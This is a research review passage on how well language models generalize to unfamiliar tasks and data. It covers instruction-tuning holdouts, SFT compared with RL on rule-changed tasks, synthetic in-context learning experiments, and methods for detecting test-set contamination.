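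Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, withheld four tasks from the training of a single model: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word. Their collection had 62 datasets in 12 tasks. The model, T0, is a T5 with 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 withheld datasets. The researchers reported the median score across several wordings of each instruction rather than the best score.

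Even the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 improved, which conflicts with FLAN's result for small models. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's different pretraining or their more varied prompt wordings could explain this. Some of T0's lead over GPT-3 may come from how badly GPT-3 handled instructions. Brown and colleagues reported 63.5% for GPT-3 on RTE, a two-label NLI dataset. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings, the published one gave 58.8% and the other nine were about as accurate as guessing.

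### More than 1,600 tasks

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, assembled by 88 contributors. The researchers held out 154 tasks of 12 types, including 119 tasks in English, and removed any training task built from the same dataset as a test task. That left 757 training tasks for the English test. They tuned T5 on these and called the resulting model Tk-Instruct.

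The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely an output's wording matches the correct answer. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Model or method | Withheld English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a demonstration | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, not instruction-tuned | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
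| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 fine-tuned on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

The last row lets us calculate a target drop for tasks instead of domains. Tk-Instruct scored 12.3 points below a model of the same size that had 1,000 labeled examples of each test task. On the 35 tasks in other languages, the gap for the multilingual version was 27.9 points (66.1 against 94.0).

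T0 scores barely higher than the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions, which are long definitions, look too different from the ones T0 was trained on. If so, T0's skill at new tasks does not generalize to unfamiliar styles of instruction.

These scores are not zero-shot, because each prompt contained two demonstrations as well as the definition. A smaller Tk-Instruct with 3 billion parameters scored 45.0 when trained and tested with definitions alone, and 54.3 when trained and tested with the two demonstrations as well.

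Adding more training tasks kept improving performance on unseen tasks, but adding more examples of each task stopped helping beyond about 64. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) tracked the error on individual unseen tasks during instruction tuning and found that most of the improvement came early. Both results would make sense if tuning mainly teaches a model to act on instructions using skills it already has from pretraining, but neither study establishes that.

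### How new a withheld task is

If two sentences mean the same thing, each entails the other. A model trained to recognize paraphrases has therefore been trained on labeled examples of one kind of entailment, even if its training data included no NLI dataset.

Wei and colleagues left paraphrase datasets out of training whenever they tested natural language inference (NLI), because the two tasks are similar. They kept the datasets in which a model chooses the right ending for a story or sentence. Sanh and colleagues trained on paraphrases but withheld sentence completion, partly because it might be too similar to NLI. Both models count as never having seen NLI, yet each trained on a type of task that the other group left out at least partly because of its similarity to NLI.

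Reading comprehension is also similar to NLI. The version of FLAN tested on NLI was still trained on questions about passages, some with yes-or-no answers. Answering "Did the library move in 1961?" from the library passage is nearly the same task as deciding whether the passage entails "The library moved in 1961." The formats differ, but both require checking a claim against a text.

Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that task categories are fuzzy and say they grouped datasets by format rather than by the skill required. No grouping would fully separate the tasks, since almost any two language tasks share some skill. A good score on withheld NLI shows that a model can perform the task without labeled examples of it, but not that it worked out entailment from the instruction alone.

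### A card game with changed rules

Researchers can control more tightly how new a test task is by changing only one rule of the training task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In its card game, a model receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For the cards 1, 3, K and 6, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the test rule. The prompt always states the rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

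Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the kind of fine-tuning discussed so far, raises the probability of one given correct answer y* to the input x. It maximizes

log P(y* | x)

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers y, a program scores each with a reward r(x,y), and training maximizes the average reward:

Σ P(y|x) · r(x,y)

Many hands of cards have several solutions. SFT favors the one in the training data, while RL rewards any formula that works.

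Chu and colleagues started both methods from the same checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already received some SFT, and gave each method the same amount of computation. They ran a similar test on text-based street navigation, training with compass directions and testing with "left" and "right". The table shows the success rate in percent for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation.

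| Test with changed rules | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The collapse of SFT is more striking than the card-game evidence for RL, which is modest even though the paper's title became a slogan. The RL model still failed on 85% of the hands. It could also revise its answers after feedback from the checking program, which made a large difference. In a separate comparison at equal computation, RL gained 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one. RL also failed without the initial SFT, because the model's rambling answers earned no reward.

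### Why the supervised models collapsed

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and found that the model was still applying the training rule. A Llama model solved 71% of hands under that rule and none under the new rules. When they stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one, the model scored 68%. Since the rule had never varied in training, the model could fit the training data without using the rule stated in the prompt.

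They then varied the rule in training, added worked reasoning to the answers, or did both. The table shows the results for a Qwen model, in percent.

| Training | J, Q, K = 10 | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, one rule | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 |
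| RL after brief SFT on worked reasoning | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the rule, as the middle column shows, but it hardly helped on the test that Chu and colleagues had used. That test combines a new rule with arithmetic on numbers above 10, which the model had not seen in training, and only worked reasoning solved the problem of unfamiliar arithmetic.

The rebuttal shows that SFT on good data can match RL here, but the worked reasoning in that data came from a model that had first learned the game through RL, with the wrong solutions filtered out. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including those with changed rules, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

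*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tracked performance on the same card game throughout training. At an early SFT checkpoint, a Qwen model solved 20.1% of hands under the training rule and 19.7% under the changed rule. By the last checkpoint, it solved 67.5% and 12.8%. RL from a checkpoint about halfway through SFT raised the changed-rule score from 14.1% to 19.7%, matching the early peak, while RL from the last checkpoint lowered it to 9.8%. In these experiments, RL mostly restored an ability that SFT had weakened. As with the OPT models on HANS, a developer would need labeled examples under the new rule to find the early peak.

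### From mathematics to other subjects

Two studies from 2026 tested a more realistic change by training models on mathematics problems and testing them on other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming.

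Scores on several tests fell at first and then recovered, whereas performance in the card game peaked early and then fell. The card game's training answers were short, and long solutions take more training to learn. The same training also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Weaker models gained little or nothing from it.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that most comparisons give RL more data. In their experiment, the model generated eight attempts at each problem during RL but received one correct solution per problem during SFT. RL raised a Qwen model's average on twelve non-mathematical tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT did worse. SFT caught up when it used as many solutions as RL had generated, about 138,000 including wrong ones. SFT overtook RL when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model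 and 10% from a larger one, so the best supervised data again depended on running RL first.

Part of RL's advantage in this study may come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with mostly ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7 and one of the SFT models scored 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so that SFT model must usually have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read.

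*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT quickly adds highly specialized internal features, while RL largely preserves those of the base model. This is consistent with the collapse in the card game, but it doesn't establish how much the effect depends on the SFT data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalization after SFT may result from unfavorable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. The card-game and mathematics results support this view, since changing the data or the length of training changed the outcome, often by more than the gap between SFT and RL.

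### Why current models are hard to test this way

Withholding a task requires control over the training data. Wei and colleagues had to tune a separate model for each group of tasks they withheld, and each run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores built for machine learning. Only the developer of a leading commercial model could withhold tasks from its training, and outsiders usually don't know which tasks that training included.

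This was already a problem in 2022, when Wang and colleagues could guarantee that Tk-Instruct had not been trained on their test tasks but could not tell whether InstructGPT had been, because OpenAI had not released its data. InstructGPT's score of 52.1 may therefore include tasks it was trained on.

Researchers can choose the tuning tasks for an open pretrained model themselves and leave out the ones they want to test. The pretraining text may still contain solved examples of those tasks, such as the websites Sanh and colleagues mention that list trivia questions with their answers. For a closed model, the practical alternative is to invent a task, or change a rule in an existing one, after the model's release.

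## Models trained on artificial data with a known distribution

Even a newly invented task may resemble something in the web text a model was pretrained on. Researchers can rule this out by generating all the training data themselves. They then know what the data contains, how often each item appears and what is missing.

Much of this work uses mathematical functions instead of text. The researchers pick a function f, compute its value for random inputs and give the model a sequence:

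x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

The model must predict f(xₙ₊₁) using the earlier pairs as demonstrations, so this is in-context learning with numbers. The demonstrations and the test input in a sequence share one function, so nothing shifts between them. The researchers vary only whether functions of that kind appeared in pretraining.

### Choosing between familiar kinds of function

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on about a billion such sequences. One experiment used linear functions, which multiply each of 20 input numbers by a coefficient and add up the results. In "dense" functions all 20 coefficients are nonzero, and in "sparse" functions only two are.

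The difference between dense and sparse functions matters when the prompt is short. Sixteen examples give 16 equations for 20 unknown coefficients, so no method can recover a dense function exactly. They are usually enough to find a sparse function if the method searches for a sparse solution. The best prediction therefore depends on whether the function is dense or sparse, which the model has to infer from the examples.

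A model trained on an equal mixture of the two families did about as well on each as a model trained on that family alone. Earlier work had shown that these specialized models were nearly optimal. The specialized models did poorly on each other's functions, even though both families contain only linear functions.

Functions with about four nonzero coefficients belong to neither family. The mixture model's predictions for these functions fell between those of the two specialized models. This suggested the mixture model might be able to blend families it had learned separately.

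### Sums and extremes the model had not seen

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on sequences drawn half from straight lines, βx, and half from cosine waves, β cos(2πωx), where β is a random coefficient and ω is the frequency. No training sequence came from a sum of the two. They then gave the model examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave.

If the line is 2x, the wave is 2 cos(2πx) and each has a weight of one half, their weighted sum is x + cos(2πx).

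| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wave | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Half of each | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |

Every training line has opposite values at −1 and 1, and every training wave has equal values there. The sum of the line and the wave has the values 0 and 2 at those points, so no function from either family fits it. Someone who plotted enough points of the sum would see a wave that rises from left to right. The model predicted well when given a pure line or a pure wave, but its predictions were erratic when both contributed substantially. When one dominated, the predictions were reasonable because a function from one of the training families nearly fit.

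The researchers also tested extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than about 100 of the billion sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still worked at fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes.

Yadlowsky and colleagues plot these failures for individual prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report average errors for a similar experiment in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained two models on the waves sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One was also trained on sin 3x, and the other on weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x. They then tested both on six kinds of sum that neither had been trained on. With more than 30 examples in the prompt, the mean squared error was 0.051 for the model trained only on single waves and about thirty times lower, at 0.0017, for the model also trained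 on sums.

A model tested on a new family of functions seems to approximate them with the closest functions from the families it was trained on. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), models trained on one family and tested on another made nearly the same predictions as the best-fitting function from the training family. A model trained on three families did about as well on four new ones as the best of three specialized models.

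### Training on several subspaces

Other researchers have found conditions under which a model succeeds on combinations it never saw. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied linear functions whose coefficients come from one or more subspaces in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, first released in 2025. A subspace is a set of functions closed under scaling and adding.

In an example with three inputs, a, b and c, some training functions use only a, such as 2a or −a, and the rest use only b, such as 3b. These two groups form two subspaces. The function a + b never appears in training, but it lies in the subspaces' span, which contains every function that can be made by scaling and adding training functions. The function c lies outside the span.

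Kwon and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. They proved that if it is trained optimally on several subspaces, it can predict any function in their span, provided the prompts are long enough. With unlimited examples, the model in effect recovers the coefficients w of the test function and keeps only Pw, the part that lies in the span. Its expected squared error is

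E‖w − Pw‖² + σ²

where σ² is the random noise in the labels, which no method can predict. For a function in the span, Pw = w, so only the noise remains. If the training functions come from a single subspace with r dimensions and the test functions lie at an angle θ to it, the error is

r · sin²θ + σ²

In the three-input example, a model trained only on functions of *a* would treat *a* + *b* as *a*. The angle θ between *a* + *b* and *a* is 45°, so the model misses sin²θ = ½ of the function's variance.

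The guarantee can require very long prompts. For two five-dimensional subspaces and no noise, the theorem requires more than 539 examples per prompt to ensure an error below 0.1, where the worst error is 5. But small GPT-2 models trained with 150 examples per prompt showed the pattern the theory predicts.

A follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), proves that training on several subspaces does not help outside their joint span. If the span has q dimensions, the error outside it is q · sin²θ + σ², and GPT-2's error again matched the prediction.

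### How varied the training functions must be

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the space of linear functions a model must be trained on before it can generalize to the rest. They used functions of ten inputs whose coefficient vectors have length 1, so each function is a point on a sphere. They trained 12 models, each on the functions within a certain angle of a fixed point, from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere).

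Models trained on a cap of less than about 120° did well only on functions inside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well on the whole sphere, including on functions pointing almost directly away from the cap's center. Adding noise to the labels raised the threshold to about 135°, while changing the number of inputs or layers had little effect.

This threshold is high, since a 120° cap covers three quarters of the sphere for functions of three inputs and about 94% for functions of ten. The number of different training functions also matters, because models trained on too few memorized them and failed even on new functions from the same cap.

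Generalizing beyond the cap means giving up some accuracy inside it. With short prompts, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate inside them than least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, because they had learned roughly where the function would lie. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. A model that made perfect use of its training distribution would rule out every function outside it, so a model can succeed there only if it is less specialized than it could be.

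These results also show that a model does not always generalize to a function that lies in the span of its training functions. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions, so its span includes every linear function, yet a model trained on it did badly outside the cap. This result may differ from Kwon and colleagues' because each of their training functions was as likely as its negative, whereas a narrow cap favors one direction.

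### Why the findings are compatible

The successes mostly involve linear functions. Given enough examples, least squares finds the right answer for any linear function, so a model that learns something like it from some linear functions can use it on others. Goddard and colleagues describe their test as a form of covariate shift, since only the mix of functions changes. In the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the relation between the examples and the answer changes too, and neither the method for lines nor the method for waves gives the right prediction for the sum of a line and a wave.

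Kwon and colleagues make a similar distinction. They trained on functions from one family, while Yadlowsky and colleagues mixed several. The span alone cannot explain the difference, because a line plus a wave is also a sum of two training functions. But those waves could have any frequency, so the model had to find the frequency as well as the coefficients and could not rely on a short, fixed list of functions.

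Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on three waves with fixed frequencies, each shown separately, and it predicted all of their sums well. This conflicts with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose single-wave model also had fixed frequencies but did badly on most sums. Zhang's prompts contained at most 40 examples, compared with 150 for Kwon's, which might explain the difference.

### Typos in simple stories

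Researchers can similarly control training data made of real words. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 25 million weights from scratch in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), using TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain essentially no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo does not change how a word is divided into tokens.

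The researchers then added typos to new stories by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one near it on the keyboard or changing the capitalization. To see how the model responded, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The number of different features active in a story rose steadily with the share of words with typos, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word had one.

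Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts. The experiment shows that unfamiliar spelling changes the model's internal activity, but feature counts do not measure how much worse the model would do at a task. Random typos also make text more varied, which could activate more features even in a model that had seen many typos. Comparing this model with one trained on misspelled stories would help separate the effect of unfamiliar spelling from that of more varied text.

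The researchers also added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to three web-trained models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 |

These models had almost certainly seen many typos in pretraining, so a complete lack of exposure cannot explain their losses. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of the words had typos, but only another 6.1 when the share rose to 75%. Perhaps the models had memorized some questions, and a single typo was enough to disrupt their recall. The drops were somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

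### What small models can show about web-trained ones

Experiments with small models can refute general claims, such as that transformers automatically combine skills they learned separately, or that they are always limited to the tasks in their training data. But these experiments cannot measure how often a model trained on web text encounters something truly unfamiliar. Web text may be varied enough to put a model above a diversity threshold like the one Goddard and colleagues found, but that threshold is based on the angle between tasks, which nobody knows how to measure for language.

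Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a family of functions, or a weighted sum of two, would correspond to in natural language. They tried to make their set-up more like a language model by turning the numbers into tokens, but could not train the resulting model successfully. The set-up also leaves out written instructions, which people routinely give to language models. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) calls for studies of generalization that go beyond solved examples.

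Wang and colleagues looked for the same limits in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They gave it pairs of words, using a random formula applied to the first word's vector to determine which of ten label words came second. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but it did much better when the answer appeared earlier in the prompt. A GPT-2 model trained on the formula task learned to do it, which shows that the task can be learned. But the task is very unlike anything a user would ask for, so failing at it is little evidence of how well a model would handle an unfamiliar kind of review.

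Practice with combinations also helped in a more practical test, but much less than it had with waves. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to call software tools, using either tasks that needed one tool or a mixture that included tasks needing several. They then tested both versions on new combinations of tools, with 16 examples in the prompt. The version trained on single tools scored 26.3%, and the version trained on the mixture scored 32.0%.

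Wang and colleagues argue that when large models succeed at tasks that seem new, the pretraining text may have contained similar tasks. This is plausible, but unless someone can search that text, the same explanation could be given for almost any success. Lampinen and colleagues used invented facts, so the answers could not have appeared in the pretraining text, though similar questions could have.

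## Whether pretraining data already covers the test sets

BOSS could not determine which of its datasets were unfamiliar to the large models it prompted. Pretraining data drawn from much of the web probably includes a great many film reviews and tweets, and it may include the test items too. The term "contamination" often covers three separate claims, each with different consequences for a score reported as out-of-distribution.

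### Test items, task examples and similar text

| What the training data contained | Example | What a high score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The test items with their answers | A web page with the exam questions and an answer key | The model remembered the answers |
| Labeled examples of the task | NLI pairs from other datasets, used in instruction tuning | The model had practiced the task, so the test was not really zero-shot |
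| Text like the test inputs | Film reviews from other websites | The model can handle this kind of text, but might not handle text unlike anything it has read |

The first two cases are contamination and the third is coverage. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) points out that finding a test input in the training data does not prove contamination, because the input must appear with its label.

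How often pretraining data includes a test example's label along with its text depends on the task. A web page with an Amazon review usually shows the star rating next to it, so ordinary web text contains sentiment labels. For tweets, the annotators' labels normally appear only in the dataset's files, so pretraining data could include every tweet in a test set without any of the labels used to score the model.

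Overlap between pretraining data and test sets is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how a model would perform on text that its developers could not have included. It is not a problem for someone who only wants to classify tweets, since a model that does this well because it was trained on millions of tweets will probably do well on next week's too.

### Datasets released before and after the training data

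Li and Flanigan looked for contamination by comparing dates. They prompted 12 models, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, OPT and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets, and checked whether each model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the developers had collected the model's training data, and in the rest it came out afterward.

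Models beat a constant-answer baseline significantly more often on the earlier datasets, both zero-shot and with demonstrations. The later datasets do not seem to be harder, since a fine-tuned model's accuracy was unrelated to the dataset's release year (R² = 0.001).

Li and Flanigan took the 56 later pairs and excluded five in which the model could write examples of the task on request, which left 51 with no sign of contamination. The model significantly beat the constant answer in only one of these, an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 on sentiment in political news.

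Most of the 51 pairs involve weak models, so this is limited evidence that prompted models could not do unfamiliar tasks at all. By the published dates, 28 pairs belong to four models whose training data ends in 2020 or earlier. Another 16 belong to newer open models, which as a group scored about as well as always giving the same answer, even on older datasets. Only seven belong to the three newest OpenAI models, which also account for all five excluded pairs. The exclusion rule is also debatable, because a model might be able to write an NLI example after reading a description of the task.

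The other evidence has similar weaknesses. Li and Flanigan searched the instruction data for Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and found eight examples of the SST-2 task. Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2, but it also gained 24.2 points on a dataset where they found no examples. Learning to follow instructions may explain both gains.

The newest model in the study dates from March 2023, and the study's most pessimistic result does not hold for later models. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered questions about invented celebrities almost perfectly when the descriptions were in its prompt. Later models can also answer technical questions based on papers that appeared after their training cutoff.

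The GPT-3 models did unusually well on FOMC, a dataset released after their training data was collected. Its creators had tested these models before publishing the dataset, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used the data the creators sent. A recent release date is therefore weaker protection against contamination when researchers have already sent the test items to the model's developer.

### Questions written after the cutoff

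The BOSS researchers regard a shift in time as the only confirmed shift for large prompted models, and call for tests on data newer than the pretraining text. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in mathematics and physics. They collected papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 questions based on theorems in them. Each question had a single correct answer and required more than five steps of reasoning. Eight models, with training-data cutoffs ranging from October 2023 to January 2025, answered the questions without web access.

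The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from 400 of the papers' abstracts. The table shows accuracy in percent for the three models they ran on both tests.

| Model | Physics reasoning, before cutoff | Physics reasoning, after cutoff | Blanks, before cutoff | Blanks, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 40.5 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
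| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3 | 16.8 | 34.2 | 32.7 |

None of the eight models did worse on physics questions from after its cutoff. Across both subjects, the average score rose by 2.2 points. The researchers call this rise statistically significant, but they treated the 16 results as independent even though the models answered the same questions. The later questions may just have been slightly easier.

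All three models did slightly worse at filling in the blanks in abstracts from after the cutoff. Three other models, tested on a different set of abstracts, lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. The models may have remembered some of the older abstracts, or the newer ones may have used less familiar terms.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the way researchers write the questions can hide contamination. Earlier work had found that scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, dropped clearly after the cutoff, but the drop disappeared when a language model reworded the problems. A model may therefore have read the source material even if its scores stay steady over time, though steady scores do suggest that reading it gave little help with the reworded questions.

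Time can matter more for other kinds of text. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on snapshots of the web from different years, then fine-tuned and tested them on five datasets of dated text. Scores were lower when the test text was newer or older than the pretraining text. Fine-tuning did not remove this loss, which was greater for a model with 1.5 billion weights than for one with 20 million. A new model can therefore be at a slight disadvantage on an old test set, even though the test set has had more time to get into the model's pretraining data.

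But newer text may still be familiar. A restaurant review written next month will probably look much like one from last year. When Chen and colleagues tested their self-harm classifier on later notes from the same hospital, its score barely changed. Testing on text from after the training cutoff can rule out memorized items if nobody has leaked them, but the model may still have been trained on the task and on a lot of similar text. As the BOSS paper notes, a shift in time is easier to confirm than other shifts, but it may also be one of the mildest.

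### Why removing overlapping items changes little

Developers of large models often search the pretraining text for runs of words that also occur in a test set. They then remove the matching test items and compare the score on the rest with the full score. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work and reports that the difference is generally small, even when many items match. The score on the remaining items can be slightly higher than the full score.

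A simple calculation shows why. Let c be the share of test items that overlap, m the model's accuracy on them and a its accuracy on the rest. Then

full score − score without overlapping items = c · (m − a)

If 10% of the test items overlap with the pretraining data, and the model gets 95% of those and 75% of the others right, removing the overlapping items lowers the score by only 2 points, from 77% to 75%. Contamination has a large effect on the overall score only if many items overlap and the model would otherwise get many of them wrong.

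The difference can also be small because the search misses most of the overlap. Matching runs of words, called n-grams, finds only exact copies. Hartill and colleagues give two exam questions as an example, "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" and "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?" They share only the words "air pressure", but the answer to both is "barometer", so a model that has memorized one could answer the other.

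Suppose a model has effectively memorized 40 of 100 test items and gets 95% of them right, compared with 70% of the other 60. Its full score is 80%. If researchers find and remove only half of the memorized items, the model scores about 76% on the remaining 80. They would conclude that contamination had added about 4 points to the full score, when it had added 10.

Hartill and colleagues looked for paraphrases by comparing vectors that represent meaning. For a test item e and a training item t, each with a question q and an answer a, they calculated

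similarity = 100 · (cos(e_q, t_q) + cos(e_a, t_a)) / 2

They kept a test item only if its most similar training item scored below 60 and shared no answer words with it. This left 652 of 3,277 questions in DROP, a reading comprehension dataset that requires numerical reasoning, and 197 of 1,688 in ROPES, which requires reasoning about cause and effect.

They then trained two copies of BART, a fairly small pretrained model, on the same question-answering datasets. One copy also trained on artificial exercises in simple numerical reasoning. On the remaining questions, this copy scored 9.0% higher on DROP and 25.7% higher on ROPES. Both copies had the same pretraining, so any answers memorized there were available to both. The gain is good evidence that the exercises taught a skill the model could use on new questions.

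Overlap can also lower a score. Hartill and colleagues removed near-duplicate training questions and found that BART improved on test questions that had similar wording to training questions but different answers.

### Counting related phrases in the pretraining text

A model can benefit from related text even if no test item appears in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured this for the Pythia models, whose pretraining text, the Pile, is public. Their method has four steps:

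1. Take solved examples of a task, and pair the n-grams in each input with the n-grams in its correct output.
2. Keep the pairs that are close in meaning, such as a German phrase and its English translation.
3. Count the documents in the Pile that contain both members of a pair, and those that contain the input phrase.
4. Compare the resulting frequencies with the probabilities that the model gives to the same output phrases.

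If s_x is the input phrase, s_y the output phrase and C the count, the frequency is

P(s_y | s_x) = C(s_x, s_y) / C(s_x)

For example, if 500 documents contain "capital of Australia" and 400 of them also contain "Canberra", the frequency is 0.8. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between these frequencies and the model's probabilities. A high correlation means the model tends to assign higher probabilities to associations that are more common in its pretraining text.

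| Task | Correlation with phrase frequencies | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Stronger |
| Exam questions that require facts (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Weaker |
| Exam questions that require reasoning (MMLU) | Lower for short phrases | Weaker |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | Further from the Pile's frequencies |

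In all but the smallest models, performance on all four datasets generally rose with the number of related phrase pairs in the Pile. Translation, for example, was better for languages with more such pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to translate from related text without copying the associations it has read. They found no long runs of words shared by the Pile and the test sets, so exact copies of test items are unlikely to explain the result.

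However, Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of this correlation, so a poor choice of phrase pairs could make a model appear to generalize. The mathematics result is also hard to apply to newer models, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

The trivia result is relevant to SearchQA, the quiz-show dataset in BOSS. If trivia performance depends on how often the pretraining text links a question to its answer, much of the prompted GPT-3.5 models' lead over T5 on SearchQA probably comes from knowledge rather than from better reading of unfamiliar documents. Wang and colleagues did not trace performance on NLI or sentiment analysis to the pretraining data.

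### Removing a whole style from the training images

Counting phrases shows that coverage correlates with good performance. To find out whether it causes good performance, researchers have to remove one kind of data, train a new model on the rest and test it on the kind they removed. The clearest such experiment used images.

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its training data comes from the web and includes many sketches and paintings. That may be why it does much better than older classifiers on such images, a result many researchers took as evidence of better generalization. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labeled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They applied these classifiers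 to a large web collection, trained new CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images, and removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

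Replacing 13 million photographs in the training data with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed it on photographs. The models had the same design and number of training images, so the difference must come from the kind of images. Leaving out renditions had a similar relative effect in models trained on 4 to 57 million images.

The experiment also explains why CLIP still did well in an earlier study, in which some of the same researchers removed training images that closely resembled the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. The same could be true of text. If developers delete the SST-2 reviews from a web scrape, millions of other film reviews remain, so a small change in the score is weak evidence that the model could handle reviews without having read any.

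The model trained only on photographs still classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

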